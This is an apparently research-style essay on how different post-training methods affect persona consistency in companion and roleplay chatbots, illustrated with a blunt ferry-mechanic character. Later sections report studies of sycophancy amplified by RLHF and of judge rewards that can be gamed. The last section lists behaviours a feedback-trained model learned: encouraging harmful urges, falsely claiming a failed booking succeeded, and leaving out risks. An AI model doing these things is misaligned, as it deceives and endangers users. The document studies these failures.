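Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory covers, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is an alien agent, or "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. On an intermediate view, training might create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

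The router is the most relevant possibility for companion apps. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try out characters until one holds the user's attention. Each reply would still sound like a character, and none of the characters would need to want the user to stay. But Hanne's gradual change into someone more flattering would be the behaviour that training rewarded, and nobody could predict it from her description.

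Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most behaviour to come from characters. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the base model already has, and reusing a learned character is simpler than building a new source of goals. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

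Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training runs will give language models more opportunity to develop such behaviour. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that their theory did not seem to them to become a worse guide, but they offer no measurement of this.

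Other researchers make a similar distinction between kinds of training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes the assistant as, to a first approximation, a recombination of characters the model already knew, but adds in a footnote that this is less likely to hold for RLVR than for training on instructions. A commenter on the post argues that a model that repeatedly sees the results of its own actions will develop a central self that is more than one role among many.

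Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the more general principle that training favours internal patterns that lead to behaviour that reinforces them. A character is one such pattern, and a habit that belongs to no character could be another. This fits the reweighting formula, in which a reply gains probability because of its score, regardless of which pattern produced the reply.

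Persona consistency depends in practice on whether knowing the character still helps predict what the model does after heavy reinforcement learning. If it helps less and less, a better character description won't fix the problem.

### The underspecified assistant

Even if post-training selects a character, that character may be poorly defined. nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers asked language models to play an assistant that no existing text described, and defined it by little more than being helpful, honest and harmless, so the model had to fill in the rest. Later models could also draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots, so public discussion helped shape the character.

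In comments on the essay, nostalgebraist connects this to consistency. Users could predict a refusal from a fully written character by knowing what that character is like. But if the character is thin, each new sample may interpret the assistant differently, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next. The same argument applies to a companion like Hanne. If her file gives only her age, job and bluntness, nearly everything else about her is open in each new conversation.

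The commenter evhub objected to part of this, arguing that discussion of misbehaving AI in the training text might shift the odds between a good character and a bad one by a couple of bits, while post-training applies far more pressure. Two bits is a factor of 4. Under the reweighting formula, a reward difference of 2 at $\beta=0.2$ changes the odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

That factor applies only where the two characters' replies get different scores. If both behave identically on every training prompt, the reward leaves their original odds unchanged, just as Hanne keeps her 90% when both styles solve the problem equally often. Another commenter on *the void* made essentially this point: many possible characters avoid bad outputs during training. The reply is convincing up to a point. Post-training can overwhelm the starting odds on what it tests, but it probably doesn't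 test Hanne's opinion of her brother.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may settle the character without anyone describing it. A commenter gives the example of a model that steers every story towards a wedding party. The model is no longer uncertain about where the story is going, so it can build towards the ending from the start. A heavily trained assistant might have equally little uncertainty about its own character. A thin description would then still leave the character's traits to chance, but those traits would be stable.

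The comments also include a way to test the claim. If models are inconsistent because their character is thinly defined, a base model trained to imitate a well-documented real person should be more consistent than one trained to be a generic assistant. One commenter suggests using Abraham Lincoln. nostalgebraist had already trained a chatbot on their own blog, but says it was not a clean experiment, partly because its early versions used GPT-2, which is weak by current standards.

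### Predictions that experiments can test

The theories make different predictions about what post-training does to a persona, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Basis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR weakens a character's style most when that style goes with wrong answers | Reweighting formula | Characters who solve the problems well lose just as much |
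| When training includes persona prompts, accuracy differs less between personas | Proposition 1 | The weakest personas stay far behind after training |
| Rewarding one trait also changes untrained traits that tend to go with it | Persona selection model | Only the rewarded trait changes, or the others change in no predictable direction |
| Blunt replies affect the assistant less if the training prompts ask for a blunt character | Persona selection model | The assistant becomes equally curt with and without those prompts |
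| As reinforcement learning increases, a character description predicts behaviour less well | Objection that some behaviour belongs to no character | The description predicts behaviour equally well after heavy training |
| Training on a detailed character gives more consistent replies than training on a thin one | nostalgebraist's argument | Both are equally consistent after the same amount of training |

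## Experiments that train models to play assigned characters

Researchers can test how a training method affects a character by training copies of one model with different methods and having every copy play the same roles. But they usually change the training text along with the method, so it can be hard to tell which of the two caused any differences between the copies.

### Maths training and its side effects

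Oh and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They started every copy from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and used the same grade-school maths problems for all of them. They trained some copies with SFT on the problems' supplied solutions, others with RLVR, and the rest by distillation from a larger model. They didn't train any copy with RLHF, so the experiment can't show how a reward model affects a character.

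In some runs, each problem came with a system message describing one of 25 characters, such as an anxious person, a farmer or Harry Potter. RLVR with these messages is called PerMix-RLVR. The researchers also tried two SFT versions, one with the plain solutions and one with solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the character's voice.

Each model then played 16 new characters in PersonaGym, a benchmark in which LLM judges score a character's answers from 1 to 5. The persona consistency score reflects whether the character keeps its identity under questioning, and the linguistic habits score reflects its tone, jargon and style. The last column gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, averaged over the 16 characters.

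| Training | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 2.44 | 42.5% |
| SFT, plain solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 | 34.6% |
| SFT, characters in prompts, plain solutions | 2.88 | 2.41 | 34.2% |
| SFT, characters in prompts, solutions in their voices | 3.31 | 2.25 | 37.4% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 46.8% |
| PerMix-RLVR (characters in prompts) | 3.41 | 2.44 | 47.1% |
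| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 3.12 | 2.19 | 45.8% |
| The same, characters in prompts | 3.06 | 1.97 | 45.5% |
| Distillation from Llama 3.1 70B | 2.72 | 2.31 | 45.7% |
| The same, characters in prompts | 3.09 | 2.44 | 45.2% |
| Distillation from Gemma 3 27B | 3.06 | 2.47 | 45.3% |
| The same, characters in prompts | 2.97 | 2.50 | 42.3% |

SFT on plain solutions reduced persona consistency far more than RLVR did, and the drop from RLVR may not be real. The PersonaGym scores have no error bars, and all of them are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each gave every one of the 16 characters a single whole-number rating. If so, RLVR's fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a loss of four points summed over 32 ratings, while SFT's fall to 2.53 is a loss of 21. PerMix-RLVR leads SFT on solutions written in the characters' voices by only three of these points, which is too few to rank the two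 methods.

The order reverses on linguistic habits, where RLVR lost more than SFT. PersonaGym's three other tests cover a character's choices, its reasons for them, and whether it stays non-toxic under provocation. RLVR averaged 2.79 across all five tests, slightly above the starting model's 2.76, while SFT averaged 2.39. RLVR on maths thus left most of the roleplay intact but may have made the characters' speech less distinctive. That would be consistent with the reweighting formula, which predicts a loss of style, although Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't formally cover roleplay, where a good reply depends on the persona.

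### A kindergartener does geometry

The researchers also published sample answers from models playing a kindergartener who has just learned their numbers and is asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The starting model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, which fit the character but didn't answer the question. After SFT on plain solutions, the model gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$, but in the style of a textbook.

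The RLVR model's response began with the same excuse as the starting model's, but then attempted the problem. It counted steps along a number line, presented the Pythagorean theorem as a secret code, and stopped at $\sqrt{117}$, which is the right distance but not in the simplest form the question asked for. In the PerMix-RLVR model's response, the character got stuck at the square root and asked a friend who is good at maths, who gave the answer $3\sqrt{13}$.

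Oh and colleagues prefer the last answer because the child gets the difficult knowledge from somebody else. That is a clever way to be correct and stay in character, but by then the child had already put coordinates into the distance formula, which few kindergarteners can do. This is partly due to the system message, which includes an instruction to solve problems clearly. The examples illustrate the conflict between accuracy and character, but one answer per model isn't enough to tell how often each model resolves it this way.

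### Why plain solutions did so much damage

SFT on plain solutions trained the model to imitate short, impersonal explanations written by someone else. RLVR trained it on its own replies and penalized it for moving far from the starting model, which put less pressure on its voice to change. If that explains the difference, SFT on different text should do less harm.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from Qwen3-32B gave a consistency score of 3.12, compared with 2.53 for SFT on the solutions that came with the problems. Distillation here means SFT on a teacher model's text, and the distillation runs even used twice the learning rate. Rewriting the solutions in the characters' voices raised the score from 2.88 to 3.31 with the same training method and kind of prompt.

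The choice of teacher also affected the scores, for reasons that are less clear. Solutions from Llama 3.1 70B led to a score of only 2.72, although that teacher belongs to the same family as the student. Adding characters to the teacher's prompt raised this to 3.09 but slightly lowered the scores with the other two teachers. The published sample from the Qwen3 student trained this way is a long, childlike ramble that never reaches an answer.

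These results suggest that if Hanne's developer fine-tunes her on thousands of bare questions and answers about engines, she could lose some of her character in conversations unrelated to engines. Writing the same answers in her voice should avoid much of that loss, though the linguistic habits score still fell from 2.44 to 2.25 with the styled solutions.

### Accuracy under different characters

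The theory also predicted that accuracy would vary less between characters if training included persona prompts. On MATH500, the starting model's persona stability score, which compares its worst character with its best, was 0.62. Ordinary RLVR raised it to 0.68 and PerMix-RLVR to 0.82. The score improved because accuracy under the worst character rose from 28.6% to 41.0%. Accuracy under the best character also rose slightly.

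The model trained by SFT on prompts with characters and plain solutions had the highest stability score, 0.88. Its accuracy was between 33.0% and 35.3% for every character, while the starting model reached 46.0% with its best character. The SFT model was stable because it did about equally badly with every character, so stability scores should be reported with accuracies.

PerMix-RLVR's advantage shrank or vanished on tasks further from the training problems. On easy programming tasks, its stability was 0.77, up from 0.74 before training. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest, it solved an average of 3.8% of problems, compared with 5.8% for ordinary RLVR, and both were less stable than the starting model. With so few correct answers, one character who solves almost nothing pulls the stability score towards zero, so the contest results are a poor test of the prediction.

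Before these experiments, the same researchers had compared released models, which gives much weaker evidence about RLVR. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving MATH500 problems. It chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50% of cases and Qwen3-32B, which had been through RLVR, in 33%, and the rest were ties. But the models come from different companies and differ in size and in all their earlier training. Qwen3-32B also solves about 82% of these problems when playing most characters, while Llama 3.1 8B solves about 44%, and being worse at maths gives a model an advantage in playing a small child.

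### Rewarding consistency directly

Whereas Oh and colleagues rewarded correct answers and treated the character as a side effect, Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency itself. They trained a small Llama model separately for three roles: a chat partner with a detailed life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a condition such as severe imposter syndrome. Before this training, contradictions were common even though the prompts restated the model's role and the researchers regenerated replies in which it stopped playing that role.

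Training began with SFT on simulated conversations from three small models. One version of the model stopped there. Another continued with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses single replies labelled good or bad rather than pairs. The last version continued with PPO, generating replies in new conversations and receiving a reward after each one. The reward was the prompt-to-line score, which measures how well replies match the character's description, and the KTO labels came from the same kind of judgment.

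| Role | Before training | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

According to the paper's abstract, inconsistency fell by over 55%, but the results section reports increases in the consistency score of 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The effect looks larger when measured by the share of inconsistent replies, which fell from 38% to 2% for chat partners, from 18% to under 1% for students, and from 34% to 10% for patients.

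PPO barely improved on SFT in the chat partner role, probably because two of the three models that produced the training conversations were already good at it (Mistral 7B scored 0.955 and Gemma 2B scored 0.871). A Llama model could therefore improve a great deal by copying their conversations in SFT.

When playing patients, the model scored lower after SFT than any of the three models whose conversations it had learned from. The role may be harder to imitate because the therapist in these conversations has instructions to probe vague or contradictory statements. A patient who makes one has to address it in the next reply. PPO gives the model practice at this because it trains on conversations the model is having, while SFT and KTO use fixed transcripts.

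PPO's lead widened in longer conversations. At 10 utterances, counting both speakers, the patient scored 0.953 for consistency after PPO, 0.738 without training and 0.580 after KTO. At 60 utterances the scores were 0.877, 0.571 and 0.170. The patient's score after PPO therefore fell with length, though by less than half as much as the untrained model's. Abdulhai and colleagues write that consistency after PPO stays stable or improves with length, which is roughly right only for students and chat partners.

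KTO did so badly that something specific to that run may have gone wrong. The run started from the SFT model and used labels based on the score it was meant to raise, yet it ended far below its starting point on two of the three roles. The result is therefore weak evidence against preference training in general. The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's main text lists the trained model as Llama 3.1 8B and the appendix lists it as Llama 3 8B. If the appendix is right, part of the gain over the untrained model could come from a different starting point, but the comparison of SFT, KTO and PPO would still hold.

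### When the reward is also the test

PPO raised the same score it used as its reward, and the same model judged both training and test conversations. A model playing a patient can raise this score by portraying the condition more convincingly, or by mentioning a symptom in every reply because the judge always accepts that. The final score doesn't show which of these happened. The test conversations were new but reused existing personas, so they also don't show whether the model would be as consistent with a new character.

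The study includes some checks that don't depend on the reward. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, the PPO model scored 22.5% and the original 22.9%, so PPO doesn't seem to have damaged the model's ability to do ordinary tasks. People also rated ten samples per role from the trained models. Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings support the improvement, but their results section gives no separate figures for them.

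GPT-4o-mini then rated ten conversations per role on other qualities. Chat partners scored 92% for persona quality and 96% for coherence. Patients scored 65% for persona quality, 50% for coherence and 40% for adapting to the conversation. There are no such ratings for the model before PPO, so PPO may not have caused these weaknesses and may even have reduced them. Still, a model playing a patient can apparently keep to the description in nine out of ten replies without being very coherent.

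The improvement is probably partly real, because the judge's mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce a gain as large as the one for students. It is unknown how much of the improvement a person would notice. The line-to-line and question-and-answer scores would have been an easy further check, but the published comparison of training methods includes only the score used as the reward.

### Learning from selected performances

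A cheaper approach is to train models on performances that judges rate highly. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 characters from the blog posts of ordinary people, partly because a model may play a famous character from memory. They placed each character in a scene with two or three supporting characters. Three LLM judges scored the performance on eight qualities, and GPT-4o-mini settled their larger disagreements.

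One experiment trained the open model Qwen3-8B on scenes that various models had played. For SFT, it used the 50 highest-scoring scenes, split into 1,228 single-reply examples. For DPO, it used 665 pairs of replies from 50 pairs of scenes in which two models had played the same character with very different scores. On characters outside the training set, SFT raised the average score by about 22% over the starting model, and SFT followed by DPO raised it by about 28%.

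These are large gains from little data, and the final model scored higher than GPT-4.1 on six of the eight qualities. The exceptions were personality traits and immersion, which seem closest to persona fidelity. Compared with SFT alone, DPO most improved the richness of the interaction (16%) and adaptability (15%). It may have made the model's role-play livelier without making it much more faithful to the character.

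The judging is partly circular here too, because the same framework scored both the examples selected for training and the final test. Shi and colleagues found that the panel's scores had an overall correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, higher than any single judge's. The correlation was 0.56 for personality traits and only 0.42 for behavioural coherence, so SFT's reported 28% gain in behavioural coherence depends on a measure that only loosely matches human ratings.

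The main comparison also lacks a run with SFT on randomly chosen scenes and a run with DPO but no prior SFT, both of which would help explain the result. Without the random-scene run, it is unclear how much the judges' selection mattered, because any set of scenes from stronger models might have improved an 8-billion-parameter model.

### New users, characters and conversations

Companion apps constantly have to handle users and characters that were not in the training data. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested how well role-playing models do this. They used SFT to train eleven Qwen and Llama models on conversations between English-speaking users and real-world characters, then tested them on data that differed in one way at a time. Either the users had German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds,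 the characters came from fiction, or the dialogues recombined familiar material, for example into eight turns instead of four. Three LLM judges compared the models' replies with reference replies. Performance fell more as the test data differed more from the training data.

The researchers also wanted a measure that would explain the fall, and built one from mutual information, written $I$, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the user, the character and the dialogue so far, together with a generated passage of reasoning about how they fit together. Let $Y$ be the reference reply and $Y_\theta$ the model's reply. For training data $P$ and test data $Q$, the measure is

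$$\text{R-EMID}=\big[I_P(X;Y_\theta)-I_P(X;Y)\big]-\big[I_Q(X;Y_\theta)-I_Q(X;Y)\big]$$

Each bracket compares how much the model's replies depend on the situation with how much the reference replies do. If Hanne responds differently to each familiar kind of user but gives every Korean user the same gruff remark, her replies to Korean users carry little information about the situation, so the second bracket becomes strongly negative and R-EMID rises. Persona scores could miss this failure because the same gruff remark may fit her description every time.

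If the right reply to a given situation stays the same between training and test, the measure has an upper limit:

$$\text{R-EMID}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;\hat H\sum_{z\in\{u,a,d\}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{X_z}\,\|\,Q_{X_z})}+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, separately for users ($u$), characters ($a$) and dialogues ($d$). $\hat H$ is the greatest uncertainty about the replies, and $\Delta$ limits how far the model's replies as a whole differ from the references. Because of the square root, even small divergences count heavily, with 0.01 contributing a tenth as much as 1. The overall bound is also loose, since the last term adds about 2.5 even if $\Delta$ is only 0.01.

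The formula treats the three kinds of change alike, so the finding that new users pose the greatest risk comes from the experiments. That finding may depend on the test's design. The new users differed in both language and culture, while the new characters were fictional, and a base model's training data contains a great deal about famous fictional characters. A test with obscure characters and users from a neighbouring English-speaking country might produce a different ranking of the risks.

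Li and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning consistently generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. Extra training data gave mixed results, and simply adding reasoning to the training examples didn't help. They validated R-EMID by showing that it tracks the judges' verdicts across 121 combinations of model and test, so it probably misses some of what the judges miss.

### Separating the method from the data

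Four of the runs by Oh and colleagues compare SFT and RLVR, each with and without characters in the prompts. Adding characters raised persona consistency by about 0.35, both under SFT with plain solutions and under RLVR. Switching from SFT to RLVR raised it by 0.53, with or without characters. This second increase is larger, but it could come entirely from the change in training text. The switch also replaced somebody else's solutions with the model's own, and SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions did at least as well as ordinary RLVR.

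The simulated patients provide the best evidence that the training method matters. KTO and PPO started from the same SFT model and learned from the same kind of judgment, but their final scores differed by 0.565. Training in live conversation, as in the PPO run, seems to help a model play a role that has to withstand questioning, provided that the KTO run was a fair attempt. For chat partners, almost all of the gain came from SFT on good conversations, and SFT also produced most of the gain in PersonaArena.

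A fairer comparison would give SFT the same text reinforcement learning uses. Researchers could have the model converse as Hanne, train one copy with SFT on the replies the judge accepts, and train a second copy with PPO. People who were not involved in the reward could then talk to both copies.

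## Experiments on what reward models favour

Reinforcement learning helps a chat model stay in character only if the reward is higher for replies that suit that character. Researchers can check this before training a chat model by giving a reward model two replies to the same message and seeing which it scores higher.

### Whether reward models recognise good roleplay

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of pairs of replies in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. Both replies in a pair continue the same conversation under the same character description, and three annotators decided by majority which was better. The pairs cover seven abilities, including storytelling, safety and role consistency. Role consistency means keeping the character's identity, tone and worldview even when the user tries to pull the model out of character. Guessing would score about 50%.

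| Scorer | Role consistency | Average of seven abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best open general reward model on consistency (based on Tülu 3 70B) | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Worst open general reward model on consistency (OffsetBias 8B) | 39.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| CharacterRM, an earlier reward model for roleplay | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| RoleRM, the researchers' own reward model for roleplay | 80.3% | 88.3% |

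Three of the 16 open general reward models did worse than guessing on role consistency. The role consistency scores are consistent with a test of only 71 pairs, with ties counted as half, which would mean the best general model got 50 right and RoleRM got 57. That is too few pairs to rank the general models that scored between 66% and 70%. RoleRM scored lower on role consistency than on any other ability. The paper's reported gain of "over 24%" is relative to the best open model's average, a difference of about 18 percentage points.

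CharacterRM's score shows that specialised training isn't enough by itself. According to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), CharacterRM is part of CharacterEval, a benchmark of 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, so it may simply perform poorly in English. Researchers still use CharacterEval's reward model. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) used a general Qwen3 model to provide the reward during training and CharacterEval's reward model as one of the final judges.

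Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM on pairs of replies taken from annotators' rankings of five candidates at each turn. Training on neighbours in the ranking, such as second against third, failed to converge, probably because the differences were small and noisy. Using every pair, or only pairs that included the best or worst reply, worked better.

The annotators' guidelines may penalise a blunt character like Hanne, the ferry mechanic, for staying in character. Under these guidelines, the best reply should show empathy and encourage the user to continue, and a reply that halts the conversation counts among the worst. If Hanne says that the pump broke because nobody greased it and that she is going to bed, she is in character but risks last place. A reward model trained on these rankings could recognise characters well and still push all of them towards being warm and talkative. The benchmark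 would probably not reveal this, because its annotators used criteria that overlap with these guidelines.

### Rewarding several qualities at once

A rubric reward is a score from an LLM judge that follows written criteria. Developers can use one rubric for each quality they want, but then have to combine the scores. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MOA* that adding the scores up hides useful information. A long, bullet-pointed reply may score well on the character's knowledge and badly on voice, and still get a high total.

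Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to one prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. MOA, short for multi-objective alignment, changes how the group is formed and scored:

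1. The model writes 15 replies, each after a short passage of thinking in character. GPT-4o supplies a sixteenth.
2. GPT-4o scores every reply from 0 to 1 on basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style.
3. For each quality $d$, the algorithm fits a straight line to the average scores from recent training steps and calculates $u_d$, the amount by which the current average exceeds the line's prediction.
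4. It gives each quality a weight $w_d=e^{\tau u_d}/\sum_j e^{\tau u_j}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the fastest-improving quality. The quality with the largest weight becomes the pivot.
5. It keeps the largest set of replies whose order on the pivot matches their order on the weighted total. The others get an advantage of 0, so the model doesn't learn from them.

Suppose a user asks Hanne about a leaking pump, style is the pivot, and the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

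| Hanne's reply | Dialogue | Knowledge | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and blunt | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Gruff but rambling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| A complete bullet-pointed manual | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Mostly off topic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

GRPO with equal weights would reinforce the reply that reads like a manual most. MOA drops that reply because it has the highest total score but only the third-best style score, while the other three replies rank in the same order on both. However, MOA keeps the largest set of replies that share an order, so it could drop a lone blunt reply if the rest of the group read like manuals.

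Liao and colleagues also prove that their weights give faster immediate improvement than equal weights. But the proof assumes that training on one quality does not affect the others, which leaves out the conflict the method is meant to solve, so the experiments are better evidence. The table shows how versions of Qwen3 8B scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, on PersonaGym, the benchmark that Oh and colleagues also used.

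| Training | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.52 | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| SFT, then plain GRPO | 4.61 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| SFT, then MOA without steps 3 to 5 | 4.78 | 4.29 | 4.70 |
| SFT, then full MOA | 4.79 | 4.40 | 4.75 |

DPO and plain GRPO left the model worse at staying in character than SFT alone. The DPO pairs always used GPT-4o's reply as the preferred one and the SFT model's as the rejected one, so the model may have learned GPT-4o's manner more than the character's. Most of MOA's advantage over plain GRPO came from the thinking passages and the GPT-4o samples. The weighting and filtering added 0.01 to persona consistency and 0.11 to linguistic habits. With Llama 3.1 8B, they added 0.02 and 0.19. Handling the qualities separately seems to help mainly with a character's voice.

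Another experiment used one rubric at a time for training, without the weighting and filtering. Rewarding persona knowledge alone gave the highest persona consistency score of the three runs, 4.83, but the lowest score for linguistic habits, 4.16. A developer who looked only at the consistency score would choose this version of Hanne, even though it matched her way of speaking less well than the other two.

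GPT-4o scored the training replies, supplied some of them and judged the final test, so the model may have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. When Claude judged the test instead, MOA and GPT-4o tied on average, with MOA ahead on linguistic habits and behind on persona consistency. That check didn't include the SFT, DPO or GRPO models, so it doesn't show whether MOA is better than they are.

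A reward can also check that a model uses facts about its character. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for retrieving and verifying these facts in its reasoning before it replies and reports better factual accuracy and memory consistency. *CRPO* (2026), a character-centred version of GRPO, uses *Character-R1* as a baseline. This kind of reward should help Hanne remember her brother, but her bluntness is harder to check against a list of facts.

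### Whether raters prefer agreement

Preference data can also change a persona in ways that nobody wrote into a rubric. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence of this. The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human raters' choices from those features.

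"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" fitted a statistical model to predict which of two replies a human rater would prefer, based on features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The model predicted the rater's choice correctly for about 71% of new pairs, roughly as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

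That analysis didn't separate flattery from agreeing with someone who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a grader label the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. They then measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

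| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

On HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. Still, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general, even from data in which the agreement was mostly deserved. The Chatbot Arena result is also worrying for companion chatbots, because Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users, and people who use companions often want to be told who was right in a quarrel.

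Rubrics can add a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that made an LLM judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. That is a modest effect for values selected because they favoured sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

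### How a small preference wears down a blunt character

Weak preferences in the data can still have large effects on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this with the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief and $p^*$ the chance after training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over replies that correct the user. Then

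$$p^{*}-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model that almost never agrees has little agreement to amplify.

Suppose a user tells Hanne that his boat engine doesn't need oil changes because oil lasts forever. Her description says that she tells people when they are wrong, and the starting model does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 56% of comparisons, which is about the largest bias that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply's reward is then only 0.24 higher than the correcting reply's.

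| Penalty strength $\beta$ | How often Hanne agrees about the oil |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference among raters turns a blunt mechanic into one who tells people what they want to hear. She may still have the right age, job and brother, so checking her biography would miss the change. Training her firmly beforehand limits this change. If she had agreed only 1% of the time at the start, she would agree 10% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

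The example assumes that the reward model still scores agreement higher when the prompt specifies a blunt character. A good roleplay reward model should instead score the correction higher, and by the same arithmetic, training would then make Hanne blunter. The scores on RoleRMBench give some reason to doubt that general reward models adjust this well.

Even when raters prefer agreement in most pairings of an agreeing and a correcting reply, the reward model may not favour agreement on average. For example, across ten equally common pairings, raters might choose agreement 55% of the time in nine and only 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing would endanger someone. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the corrections higher on average, because the one strong rejection of agreement outweighs the nine mild preferences for it.

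Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a false belief attached to a question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then took several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

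To remedy this, the theory suggests subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep agreement at its starting level. In Hanne's case, that amount is 0.24. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. Applying it also requires a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, which is easier when the belief is about engine oil than when it is part of a user's account of a quarrel with his sister.

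They also conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. Users of a companion app do both when they rate its replies with a thumbs up or down.

### Training on users' thumbs

Developers have an incentive to train on users' reactions, which are free and plentiful. The companion app Chai has used engagement as a reward, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the risks of such training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another model gave a thumbs up or down on their behalf, and the researchers used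 KTO to train the first model on those labels. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful urge | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
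| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

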